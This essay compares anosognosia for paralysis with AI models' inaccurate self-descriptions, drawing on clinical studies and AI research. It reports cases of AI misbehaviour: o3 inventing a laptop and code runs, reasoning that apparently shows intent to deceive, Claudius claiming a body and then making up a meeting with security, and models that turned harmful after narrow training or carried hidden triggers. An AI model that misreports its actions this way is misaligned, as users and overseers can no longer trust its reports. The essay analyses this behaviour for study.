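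Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012), in *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, looked for signs of the intention to move a paralysed hand in the movements of the healthy one. If you draw straight lines with your right hand while drawing circles with your left, the lines tend to bulge into ovals, because the plan for one hand interferes with the other. The researchers blindfolded participants and asked them to draw lines with the right hand, either alone or while drawing circles with the left. They tested three anosognosic patients with complete paralysis of the left arm, five patients who had the same paralysis and knew it, ten healthy people, and two patients with motor neglect, who can move the left hand but tend not to use it.

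The anosognosic patients' lines became oval, about as much as those of healthy people who really were moving both hands, while the lines of the aware patients and of those with motor neglect did not. The anosognosic patients also believed that they were drawing the circles successfully. It is difficult to explain the ovals as the result of a story the patients made up when questioned, since that story would have had to change the movement of a hand they could not see. A related experiment found the same kind of interference in timing. According to Garbarini and Pia (2013), in *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors*, anosognosic patients took longer to reach for an easy target with the healthy hand when they were also "reaching" for a difficult one with the paralysed hand.

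*The role of motor intention in motor awareness* (Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues, 2008) used a realistic rubber hand to vary the intention and the visible result separately. Four patients with anosognosia and four without it saw the rubber hand and took it for their own left hand. The researchers told the patients to move the hand, told them that an experimenter would move it, or led them to expect no movement. They then asked whether the hand had moved.

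When the rubber hand stayed still, the anosognosic patients were more likely than the others to claim that it had moved, but only if they had meant to move it themselves. If they had expected the experimenter to move it, they noticed that it hadn't moved. They were therefore not just overlooking the left side of space, and they had no general difficulty noticing failed expectations. The aware patients never claimed that a motionless hand had moved.

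These groups are very small, but the two experiments support each other, and both count against Heilman's proposal as a general explanation. They do not, however, show that an intact intention is enough to cause anosognosia. Garbarini and Pia point out that some amputees who vividly feel themselves moving a missing hand show the same interference in the drawing task, yet they know the hand is gone. Something else must keep patients with anosognosia from correcting the false impression.

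The account also covers only some patients. Many of the patients Antoniello and Gottesman examined admitted that their arm had stayed still but went on believing that it worked, which a mistaken feeling of movement can't explain. Nor can it explain why a patient remains unaware of the paralysis after falling out of bed. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou accept that the comparator accounts for awareness of a movement at the time of the attempt, and that patients who keep the belief afterwards must have further impairments. In *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness* (2011), trying to perform an action made only three of 12 anosognosic patients more willing to acknowledge their paralysis.

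### What a text model receives instead

Pretraining includes something like the comparator's check, because the training algorithm compares the model's predictions with the text that came next. This comparison stops in ordinary use because the model has no correct text to compare its output with.

A deployed model can still get feedback from its own earlier words, the results of any tools it uses, and the user's replies. Its own words are a poor substitute for sensation because they record what the model produced, not what happened as a result, much as the brain's copy of a command to the hand doesn't show whether the hand moved. If a model writes "I have saved the file", that sentence is in the context whether or not the file exists.

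A tool result is closer to sensation, since it comes from outside the model and can contradict the model's prediction. When an attempt to save a file fails, an error message can show the failure, just as sensation from a motionless arm should show a person that the arm hasn't moved. A user's reply can also reveal a failure, though users may be mistaken and many never report one. If neither the software nor the user returns anything, the model has no evidence about the outcome. Some chatbots claim to have bodies, but making that claim doesn't give them bodily signals.

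The competing theories of anosognosia suggest three possible causes to check when a model falsely reports that it has saved a file. The log may show that the model never issued the save command, so no error could come back, as in Heilman's proposal. It may show a command but no response from the software, which resembles the missing feedback that Frith and colleagues proposed. Or it may show that the software returned an error and the model disregarded it, which is closest to Berti's damaged comparator. Each fault needs a different fix. An engineer can tell them apart by reading the log, whereas neurologists have needed experiments with rubber hands and blindfolds to distinguish the same possibilities in patients.

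The two cases are similar only in the sequence of events. A model may have left out the command because its training text contains many sentences in which people say they have done something. That explanation doesn't require a damaged intention or a false feeling of movement.

### Could activations play the part of sensation?

The activations that pass between a model's layers could count as internal signals, since the quantization experiments showed that they carry information about the model's condition. In humans, signals from inside the body, such as the heartbeat, contribute to the sense of self. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* (2018) suggests that damage around the insula, a region often associated with such signals, may cut patients off from what it feels like to move a limb.

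In Lindsey's experiment with inserted words, the model behaved even more like the comparator, because it seemed to check its output against an earlier plan. In the false hand experiment, patients' answers also depended on whether they had planned the movement they were judging.

A model's output can match its plan and still be wrong. If the plan is to write that a treaty was signed in 1848, and the model writes 1848, the two match even if the correct year was 1846. The signals from a person's arm are useful because they depend on what the arm did. A model's activations depend on its weights and the text it has received, and neither changes when a program it wrote crashes on someone else's computer.

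The brain's monitoring may not be fully independent either. If Berti's group is right, it shares a network with the function it monitors, so a useful monitor need not be a separate component. But the brain's monitor also receives signals from outside that network, from the muscles and the eyes. A model's activations could at most stand in for sensations of effort or hesitation. They may give a helpful warning that the model has not settled on one answer, but they can't show a result that has not reached the model.

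### Patients who watched themselves on video

The best-known bedside remedy shows patients the missing result. In 2009 Fotopoulou and colleagues tried it on LM, a 76-year-old woman with severe anosognosia who said that she could walk and clap her hands. They filmed her answering questions about her paralysis and trying to reach the examiner's hand, then played her a 90-second clip. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) reports that she immediately said she had not been very realistic. A month later she still knew about the paralysis. Her scores on tests of memory and reasoning had not changed, but her mood was lower.

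*Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke* (Besharati, 2015) describes two more patients, whose recovery was less simple. The researchers rated the unawareness of ED, a retired factory worker, on a scale from 0 to 10. Fifteen days after her stroke, watching the video lowered her score for the left arm from 8 to 4.5. Five days later the score had returned to its earlier level, and a second viewing lowered it to 1. The next day it was back up to 5, although she remembered the session and what she had learned in it.

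By day 41 ED was fully aware that her arm was paralysed, but she still insisted that she could walk. She said the bars on her bed were stopping her and, on another occasion, blamed her chair. Three further sessions, using a video that also showed her leg, gradually changed her mind. She remained aware of both deficits at the last assessment, 82 days after the stroke and 25 days after the final video.

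FG, a 70-year-old retired builder, had severe anosognosia for more than two months and showed no significant improvement across three assessments before he watched a video of himself on day 89. When the examiner asked afterwards if he could lift his left leg, he answered, "Yes, I can, but in the video the leg did not move." His judgements of what he could do with his left hand or both hands improved gradually and were still better 24 days later. His judgements about actions that need both legs improved less.

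Since most patients recover without treatment, ED might have improved anyway, though not so abruptly during the sessions. FG's long and stable unawareness makes him the stronger case. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, found only three video studies since 2006, covering four patients in total. The fourth patient was DT, a man in his fifties described by Allum, Whittaker and Green in *Knowing and not knowing*. The videos had dramatic effects on him too, but his unawareness came back. According to Gainotti, DT found the realisation so distressing that he eventually tried to avoid the sessions.

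Results from four patients, with no control group, can't show how often video works. The evidence for other treatments is similarly thin. Cold water in the ear, which stimulates the balance system, can restore awareness briefly, and Berti's group suggests that it activates surviving parts of the comparator. Kim and colleagues also list a study of four long-term patients whose awareness improved after they attempted actions, failed, and analysed their errors with a therapist.

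LM had remained unaware of her paralysis even when she looked directly at her paralysed arm on her good side. Besharati and colleagues offer two explanations for why the video succeeded. First, it shows patients as another person would see them, and some patients judge other people's paralysis better than their own. FG, for example, immediately saw that a paralysed man in a second video could not reach the examiner's hand. Second, patients watch the video later, when they are not trying to move, so no prediction of movement competes with what they see. The false hand experiment fits the second explanation, because patients saw a motionless hand correctly unless they had intended to move it.

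### When a model's output shows its failure

The remedy depends on a visible failure and an intact ability to recognise it from outside. A paralysed arm on a screen meets the first condition, because anyone who knows what reaching looks like can see that the patient has not reached. Some of a model's failures can also be seen in its output. If a user asks for a summary of exactly 100 words and the model writes 130, anyone can find the error by counting. Many other failures are less visible. A wrong birth date looks just like a right one, and a reference to a book that does not exist looks real until somebody checks a catalogue.

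A computer program falls between these cases, because some errors are visible in the code and others appear only when it runs. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, models that read finished programs were far too confident that the programs worked. Showing a model its own code without the error message may therefore be like showing ED a video that leaves out her left side. The same problem may explain why quantized models did not benefit from rereading their own answers.

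Even a visible failure helps only if the judge can recognise it. A stroke patient usually still knows what a moving arm looks like, but a model reviews its own work with the same weights that produced it. If it has wrongly learned that a function sorts numbers from largest to smallest, it may write a faulty program and then approve it for the same reason. A fresh conversation removes the earlier promises and explanations from the context, much as the video separates the patient from the attempt, but it doesn't correct the mistake about the function. Running the program on a list of numbers would expose the error regardless of what the model had learned.

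The general advice to show the failure from outside also applies to models, as long as the evidence contains the failure and the judge doesn't share the mistake. Whether a delay also helps is an open question, but a tester could study it easily by giving a model the same error message either in the conversation where it wrote the program or in a new one, and asking each time how likely it is to succeed at similar tasks. If the model revised its estimate only in the new conversation, its earlier text would be interfering, somewhat as patients' intentions seem to. If it revised its estimate equally well in both, the delay that seems to help patients would have no counterpart in the model.

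### Robots that keep a model of their own body

Some machines meet the clinical conditions much better than a chatbot does. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that worked out the structure of its own body. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several body models that would explain the readings. It then chose a new movement for which the models predicted different results, so that the outcome would count against some of them. After repeating this many times, it used the best model to plan how to walk.

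When the researchers removed part of a leg, the old model no longer predicted the sensor readings. The robot revised the model to fit its damaged body and found a different gait. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* likewise describes human limb movements as experiments that test beliefs about the body, and notes that paralysed patients can't perform them. The review adds that this can't fully explain anosognosia, since most paralysed people know they are paralysed.

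Bongard's robot had an accurate self-model before its injury and signals that could show when the model was out of date. If an engineer disabled the step that revises the model and then removed part of a leg, the robot would keep planning as if the leg were intact. Restoring that step should then restore an accurate self-model. It would therefore be reasonable to infer that repairing the robot's broken monitor would recover its earlier accuracy, an inference that fails for an ordinary language model.

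Mrs. M. revealed her false belief both in what she said and by choosing a two-handed task. A robot's choice of gait could reveal an outdated body model in the same way as her choice of task, even though the robot cannot tell anyone that its leg is fine.

More recent robots can learn about their bodies by watching themselves. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2025), Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson trained robots on short videos of their own movements. The robots learned to predict how their bodies would move, and could use the predictions to detect damage and adapt to it. This resembles video replay, except that the engineers built in the comparison between predicted and observed movement. In *Controlling Diverse Robots by Inferring Jacobian Fields with Deep Networks* (2025), Sizhe Lester Li and colleagues also used video to learn how each part of a robot responds to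 commands. Their method works for soft robots, which are hard to fit with internal sensors.

Connecting a language model to such a robot would not automatically give the model accurate beliefs about the robot's body. The program that controls the arm might detect a broken motor and adjust the arm's movements without sending this information to the language model. The language model could then tell a user that it can lift a heavy box when it can't. To check for this, a tester would have to damage the arm, let the control program adapt, and ask the language model what the arm can do.

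## Answering in character: self-descriptions learned from human text

When Mrs. M. said she could use both hands, she was describing hands that had worked for more than seventy years. A language model that claims to own a laptop has never owned one, so the claim must have another source.

### Where a self-description comes from

Much of an AI assistant's self-description comes from human authors. When a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives this as an example of an assistant describing itself as human by default. Nearly all the first-person sentences in the pretraining text were written by people, who had bodies and ancestors.

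Pretraining text also contains a lot about AI systems, both real and fictional. Marks and his co-authors gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and let the model finish it. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded that goal. The model probably completed the sentence as a well-known kind of fictional AI would.

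Developers also shape how an assistant describes itself. They can train it to say that it has no emotions, for example, or to give a set reply explaining that the matter is uncertain and that it was trained to say so. Marks and colleagues discuss both options. Developers can do either without finding out whether the assistant has emotions, so its answer is mainly evidence of the company's policy.

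The last source is the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of the context window. It often includes the assistant's name, job and tools. Without a system prompt, the models Variengien tested could name their family but not their version. A model that states its version correctly may just be repeating its instructions.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic combine these sources in what they call the persona selection model, an idea they say is not new. It starts from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict how a story or an argument on a web forum will continue. To do this, the language model has to represent what the people in the text know, want and are likely to say. It therefore learns to imitate a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and chatbots.

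Developers then give the model a document formatted as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model continues it with what the assistant would probably say. Post-training makes helpful and accurate continuations more likely. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training mostly determines what kind of character the assistant is, and the assistant's traits largely determine how the system behaves.

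The theory predicts that training the assistant to give a particular reply to a request will make it more like the sort of character who would reply that way. When Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. The theory explains this otherwise strange result, because someone who secretly plants security holes may well be malicious. It also explains why the same code doesn't have this broad effect when the user explicitly asks for insecure code in the training examples, since writing it is then just following instructions.

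Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside models. Lu and others found a direction in models' activations that separates the assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the models before post-training, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

Some mistakes don't look like those of any human character. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 told a user that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect and then, in the same reply, that it was correct. Marks and colleagues compare such mistakes to a character in a novel saying that water boils at 50°C, perhaps because the author doesn't know better. On their account, the model is still writing the assistant character, but badly. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because human-like errors support it and any others can be attributed to poor writing.

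Marks and colleagues also report a result that is harder to explain as answering in character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks, one that Claude tends to prefer and one that it avoids. Although the model was completing the user's words, it gave an 88% probability to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. In many variants of this test, the version before post-training usually gave probabilities near 50%. The assistant's preferences had evidently affected text outside the assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a system's behaviour the persona explains, and therefore whether something other than the persona could be what lacks awareness.

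Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, adds that longer post-training may produce systems that are less like any persona, since pretraining teaches a model to imitate people. The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* grants that the theory has had successes, but calls it an incomplete model of current and future AI behavior and considers it risky for Anthropic to base its safety plans on it.

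*Story Imprinting* (2026) says its results may conflict with the persona selection model, because the training stories contained no AIs. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories about human characters, including 100 in which a helpful adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice after somebody insults them. The trained model later gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations in which the user became rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. The assistant's only part in the training was to write a story when asked, and writing about a harmful adviser doesn't imply that the writer would give harmful advice.

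However, the assistant picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it. It copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones, and characters from universities such as Yale and Cambridge more than otherwise identical characters from less prestigious ones. The idea of a character defined by its likeness to others is therefore still plausible, but the rule for predicting how training changes that character needs revision.

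For self-assessment, the most useful part of the theory is the distinction between author and character. A novelist with no surgical training can write a surgeon who calmly explains an operation, but the character's confidence isn't evidence that the novelist can operate. A model can likewise write its assistant as an expert programmer whether or not the model can write working code. Pfau's claim that models assume human abilities is one version of this idea, in which the character's abilities are drawn from people in general.

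### The laptop that o3 did not have

The research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*). This version had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some.

A user asked o3 for a random prime number. It gave a long number and claimed to have checked it with a program, but the number was divisible by 3. When the user pointed this out, o3 said that it had miscopied the number and that the real prime was lost because it had closed the program. In other conversations, it claimed to have done the calculation on its own MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the result into its answer. It once said it had miscopied a number because the number had wrapped onto a second line of the screen.

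Chowdhury and colleagues proposed several causes as hypotheses. Some could affect any language model:

- Pretraining may leave a tendency to produce plausible falsehoods.
- Graders who can't check whether an action took place may reward a convincing account of it.
- A user who asks how the code ran has assumed that it ran, and an agreeable model may go along with this.
- A model that had a code tool during training may continue to write as if it had one when a tester takes the tool away.

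They also found that OpenAI's reasoning models made such claims more often than its other models, and suggested two possible causes specific to reasoning models. The first is that developers train these models heavily on problems where only the final answer earns a reward, so admitting that they can't do something earns nothing. Pretending to run a program might even help a model reach the right answer on some problems. The second is that OpenAI's software removes the model's private reasoning from the context after each reply. When the user then asks how the model found the number, the model no longer has a record of what it did and can only produce a plausible account.

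This last cause comes closest to what happens in patients. Mrs. M. had to explain why she had not pointed with her left hand, apparently without access to the real reason, and she gave an ordinary one. But her excuse, like that of the patient who blamed arthritis, concerned a real hand that had failed to move. A doctor could check the joints for inflammation. o3's laptop, clipboard and lost prime did not exist, so no examination could show that its account was partly right. A human programmer might give the same explanation, and coming from a human it would be a fairly good one.

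A patient's excuse also seems sincere, but a model's sincerity isn't always clear. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, a smaller model in the same series, tasks beyond its abilities, such as working out by hand exactly what a piece of code would return. They report that its written reasoning frequently revealed an intention to deceive. If a model's reasoning shows that it has not done the work but its answer contradicts this, the system contains the correct information and the comparison with unawareness fails. Without the reasoning, a reader could not tell that answer from a sincere mistake.

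### The shopkeeper in the blue blazer

The second case comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025. Anthropic and the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius, as staff called the shopkeeper, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. The system prompt described Claudius as the owner of a vending machine and gave the address of its "home office". It also told Claudius that it was "a digital agent" and that humans at Andon Labs could do physical work for it.

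On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. That night it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

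The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its private notes soon described a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, security said that somebody had modified Claudius to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the puzzled employees and stopped claiming to be human.

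Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or what ended it. The company notes that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack. Marks and colleagues cite the blazer as an example of a model writing the assistant as a literal human. This explains the content of the claim well, because most shop owners in the pretraining text wear clothes and can carry a box, but it doesn't explain why the claims began that afternoon. A second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes many mistakes by newer Claude models in the same job, but no further such episode.

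Like Claudius, some anosognosic patients would offer to deliver shopping. ED insisted for weeks that she could walk and blamed the bars on her bed for stopping her. She was wrong about one ability of a body she did have, and her claim had been true until her stroke. Claudius has no body, and no earlier version of it had delivered anything. One correct sentence in its instructions already contradicted its claim, whereas ED had to give up a belief based on a lifetime of walking.

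LM and Claudius also recovered differently. LM changed her mind after watching a video of herself, and she could give that as the reason for her now accurate account of her paralysis. Claudius stopped making its false claim after inventing a meeting. It described itself accurately again, but the reason it gave for the change was false, like its earlier claim about the blazer. Checking only whether Claudius now called itself an AI would not have revealed this.

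### Do self-descriptions predict behaviour?

Two striking conversations can't show how often a model's account of itself is wrong. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared what models report with what they do more broadly. Twelve post-trained models answered standard personality questionnaires, which cover traits such as agreeableness and self-control, and then did tasks adapted from psychology. One task measured risk-taking by having the model decide how many cards to turn over when some carried penalties. Others measured social bias, how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it gave up its answer when a user disagreed.

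Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that human research predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. A model that described itself as agreeable was not reliably more likely to give way to the user. Telling models to adopt an agreeable persona strongly raised their agreeableness scores but had almost no effect on how often they gave way.

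Han and colleagues also found that post-training made models' questionnaire answers vary less and fit together more like a human's. The self-descriptions became more coherent, but they still did not predict behaviour well. A consistent first-person account may therefore not be a sign that something stable lies behind it.

These questionnaires may be the wrong instrument, however, because broad traits only weakly predict particular actions, even in people. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026), several of the same researchers instead asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards the exact task that would follow. They replaced "I see myself as someone who is cautious" with a statement about intending to turn over cards carefully in the upcoming card game. For each model, they varied the instructions and sampling settings and checked whether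 its behaviour changed along with its self-report. They tested this first within a single conversation and then with the questions and the task in separate conversations.

The table gives the average correlations that Kocielnik and colleagues found. A negative value means that behaviour moved in the opposite direction to self-report.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
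| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving way to the user | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking with cards | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In a single conversation, the match between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour averaged 0.40 on the first three tasks, within the usual range for people's intentions and actions. The broad personality questionnaire scored no higher than 0.07 on any of them. Specific questions therefore help a great deal, but part of the benefit comes from the model seeing its own earlier answers. On giving way to the user, models described themselves similarly in both settings, but behaved differently when the questionnaire was no longer in the context. The earlier answers had been influencing the behaviour, so those answers did not measure a settled tendency.

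Self-reports still predicted behaviour in a separate session when something outside the conversation fixed that behaviour. Social bias hardly varied between sessions, presumably because training had set it. But the more firmly a model stated its intention to avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its answers were. A tester could still use such a report, but would have to treat it as evidence for the opposite of what the model claimed.

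Honesty about confidence is the task closest to self-assessment, so its correlation of 0.53 is encouraging, although Kocielnik and colleagues treat that result as provisional. Across all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a reliable positive relationship between self-reports and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations. Qwen 235B, which had done best in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving models a detailed persona made their self-reports more stable across conversations but did not restore the link with behaviour.

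A different kind of experiment gives a more favourable result. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to behave in a particular way without describing the behaviour to them. In one set of training examples, the model always took the riskier option in economic choices, and the examples avoided words such as "risk". When asked to describe its attitude to risk, the trained model chose words like "bold". Models trained to write insecure code rated their own code as less secure. Some models could report that they had a hidden behaviour that only a certain trigger would set off, though they could not normally identify the trigger.

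These models can't have copied such descriptions from the training examples or the prompt. A simple explanation, from the persona selection model, is that training on reckless choices makes the assistant a more reckless character, and a reckless character describes itself as bold. If so, the description and the behaviour share a cause, and the model doesn't need to observe its own choices.

This may also be why the results differ, since a self-description may reflect a large change in character but miss a small one. Betley and colleagues made a large change to one of a model's tendencies and asked about that tendency. Kocielnik and colleagues looked for much smaller differences, produced by changing a model's settings and instructions. All these studies deal mainly with what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A tendency to take risks can be part of a character, but the ability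 to find a 150-digit prime depends on the model's weights and tools, regardless of how the character talks.

### What a fluent account is evidence of

A statement is evidence for what it asserts if it is more likely when the assertion is true than when it is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model writes "I ran the tests" in 95% of the cases where it has run them and in 80% of the cases where it has not. The odds that it ran them change as follows:

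odds after the statement = odds before × (0.95 / 0.80)

If the odds were even to begin with, the statement raises them to about 1.19 to 1, or a probability of 54%, so it provides almost no evidence. If the model made the false claim in only 5% of cases, the same statement would raise the probability to 95%.

This calculation does not depend on how well the account is written. Detail usually makes people more believable, because inventing a line-wrapped number on a laptop screen takes a person some effort and gives others something to check. A language model can add such details as easily as leave them out. So, as a general rule, we cannot infer the state of the system from a fluent first-person account. We can do so for a particular kind of statement once somebody has measured how often a model makes it truly and how often falsely, as Betley's group in effect did for statements about risk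 and security.

The same inference fails for anosognosic patients, but for a different reason. A patient's claim about the arm is unreliable because the stroke disturbed a connection between the arm and what the patient says about it. The patient's other statements about their body are as reliable as usual, so a doctor can believe a patient who reports pain in the right knee. A model's statement about its laptop was never connected to a laptop, and there is no reason to trust its other statements about itself until someone has checked each kind.

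Training can also change what a model says about itself while its abilities stay the same. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. One version learned reactions written as if by someone who believed they were incapable, and another learned reactions to the same events written as if by someone who believed they were capable. The examples contained no factual questions.

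Wu and colleagues then gave both versions a factual quiz. When they had to choose an answer, they scored within about two percentage points of each other. When "I don't know" was also an option, the "incapable" version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often, even on questions that both versions could answer. It was also more likely to give up after being told that an answer was wrong. A user would have found it less able, even though its knowledge was nearly the same. Mrs. M. is the reverse case, because she stayed as confident as before when her arm was impaired.

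A model's abilities can also change without a matching change in how it describes them. Some of the quantized models lost much of their ability, but their answers did not reliably indicate any change. Developers who retrain an assistant to sound more modest or to write better code therefore need to measure its self-assessment gap again.

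## One patient or several: who is unaware of what

When we say "the patient does not know", we assume that the same person has the paralysed arm, is unaware of the paralysis and answers the doctor. Doctors rarely have reason to question this, since the arm, the brain and the voice belong to one body. Yet a patient can give different answers about the same arm depending on how the doctor words the question.

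### Asking from another point of view

In *Anosognosia for plegia* (2004), Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith tested 64 stroke patients with hemiplegia. They asked each patient how well they could currently do various tasks, and how well the examiner could do them if he were in the patient's condition. Some patients overestimated their own ability at two-handed tasks but not the examiner's. According to Besharati, between 15% and 50% of the anosognosic patients with right-hemisphere damage were less accurate about themselves than about the examiner.

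The question about the examiner doesn't mention paralysis, so a patient who gave him a low rating must have used some information about their own condition, even while denying that anything was wrong. Marcel and colleagues call this split awareness.

Their question changed both the body being judged and the way the patient had to think about it. *Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (2022) separated these two changes in 17 patients with anosognosia and 17 who knew they were paralysed. Besharati's thesis describes what appear to be the same experiments in more detail. Patients answered three general questions about their movement and rated their ability at seven actions, such as tying a knot, rowing a boat and climbing a ladder. They answered once from their own point of view and once as they thought their physiotherapist would. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean less awareness,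 the anosognosic patients' median was 59 when answering for themselves and 46 when answering for the physiotherapist. The aware patients' medians were 8 and 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A score of 46 is still far from awareness. The patients may also have been reporting an opinion they rejected. A physiotherapist had probably told them more than once that the arm was paralysed, and they could have remembered this but thought it was wrong. The answers to Marcel's question are harder to explain this way, because he asked for the patients' own opinion of what the examiner could do.

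The same patients also watched a 40-second video of somebody in a wheelchair who could not move their left arm or leg when asked, then rated that person's abilities. The median rating was 24 for the anosognosic patients and 7.5 for the aware patients. The thesis treats this difference as statistically significant, but the 2022 paper reports only a trend. Anosognosic patients seem to judge another person's paralysis better than their own, but they had just watched the other person fail to move and had not seen a similar video of themselves.

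A third experiment in the thesis used short stories. Some were about the patient and began "You have had a stroke", while others were about somebody else, such as Peter. The patients answered questions about what the characters thought or felt. The 19 anosognosic patients had a median of 52% correct on stories about other people and 33% on stories about themselves. Aware patients scored 77% on both. Fifteen of the 19 anosognosic patients did better on the stories about others, but three did better on those about themselves.

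Other patients deny other people's paralysis as well as their own. Besharati cites a 2011 study in which Moro and colleagues interviewed 11 anosognosic patients about themselves and about a paralysed patient sitting in front of them. Four were unaware only of their own paralysis, and the remaining seven were also unaware of the other patient's.

A patient's statements about themselves may be inconsistent. In 1988 House and Hodges described an 89-year-old woman who, when shown photographs of people with and without disabilities, chose one of a patient in a wheelchair as most like her. Aimola Davies, White and Davies, in *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments*, add that she rated the strength of her left hand at zero out of ten but insisted that she could walk upstairs if people would let her. They therefore distinguish between not experiencing a failed movement, not acknowledging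 the paralysis, and not appreciating what it prevents. This woman acknowledged her paralysis but did not appreciate what it prevented.

None of this requires there to be more than one patient. However a doctor words a question about a patient's arm, the doctor can check the answer against the same arm. But an AI assistant's "I" could refer to several things with different abilities, so the same sentence may be true of one and false of another.

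### Four things an assistant's "I" could mean

Marks and colleagues distinguish the trained network, the character it writes, and the whole system a company deploys. A single conversation could also count as the patient, because it has its own context and settings.

In an invented example, a company sells an assistant with a web search tool. The assistant's neural network cannot open a web page, but it can write a search request. The company's software then runs the search and adds the results to the context. A user who has turned search off for one conversation asks whether the trains are running tomorrow. The assistant replies, "I can't browse the web."

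| What "I" might refer to | Is the statement true? |
|---|---|
| The trained network | True if it means that the weights cannot open a page unaided; false if it means that the network has not learned to use a search tool |
| The persona | True if the character has no web access in the "story"; there is no separate fact to check |
| This conversation | True, because search is off |
| The deployed product | False, because the user can turn search on |

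The reply is accurate about the conversation but could mislead the user about the product. Saying that search is off and how to turn it on would be more helpful.

The persona is the oddest candidate, because an author can decide what a character can do. If a novelist writes a character who has no telephone, the character is telling the truth when he says he doesn't have one. Likewise, if the developer's instructions describe an assistant without web access, "I can't browse the web" is true of the character, but it still misinforms the user if the software has a working search tool.

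Now suppose search is on but the assistant still says it can't browse, perhaps because its training text describes older assistants that couldn't. The statement is then false of both the conversation and the product. This is the opposite of Mrs. M.'s error, since the assistant denies an ability it has. An assistant that claimed to have checked the timetable while search was off would resemble her more closely.

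Checking the settings and the log would reveal either error, but examining the network alone would not. A tester also has to choose the right candidate. If the tester connects the network to a search tool and finds that it can look up train times, the result is correct for that setup but wrong for a user whose search is off.

### Whether anyone is there to be unaware

Mrs. M. was the same person before her stroke, during the examination and afterwards. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that language models can't introspect because they have no subject that persists in this way. Introspection takes time, so whoever has a mental state must still be there to notice it.

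Zakharova relies partly on the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that chatbots create the illusion of a persisting interlocutor. A user seems to be talking to one partner, but each step of the conversation is processed separately. Many leading models direct each query to some of their sub-networks, and each sub-network may run in several data centres, so different machines may handle different parts of the exchange. In Birch's view, only the text of the conversation, which the system rereads at each step, connects one step to the next.

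One possible objection is that people have no persisting self either. Derek Parfit agreed, but he still thought that a person's survival depends on the right kind of psychological connections, such as memories and lasting beliefs and desires. Zakharova doubts that a transcript provides them.

Murray Shanahan's account of role play, like the persona selection model, treats the assistant as a character. This explains why users might still have the impression of a subject, since it can make sense to say that the character believes or wants something even though the model does not. Zakharova compares the assistant's reports about itself to a fictional character's diary. However rich the diary is, nobody had the experiences it describes, and a reader can't tell from it what the author was thinking. On this view, an assistant that wrongly says it can browse is unaware of its limits only in the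 way a character in a novel can be.

More than the text connects one step to the next. The same weights process every step, and they contain whatever lasting knowledge the model has. Internal activity can also carry over within a conversation, as the delayed effects of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' injections showed.

The shared weights, however, may be running thousands of conversations at once, so they connect one user's conversation to a stranger's as closely as to the next reply in the same conversation. If the weights are what persists, the subject is not the conversational partner the user has in mind. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a reply to Birch, disputes the claim that language models cannot be such partners.

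### Reports that could be about another system

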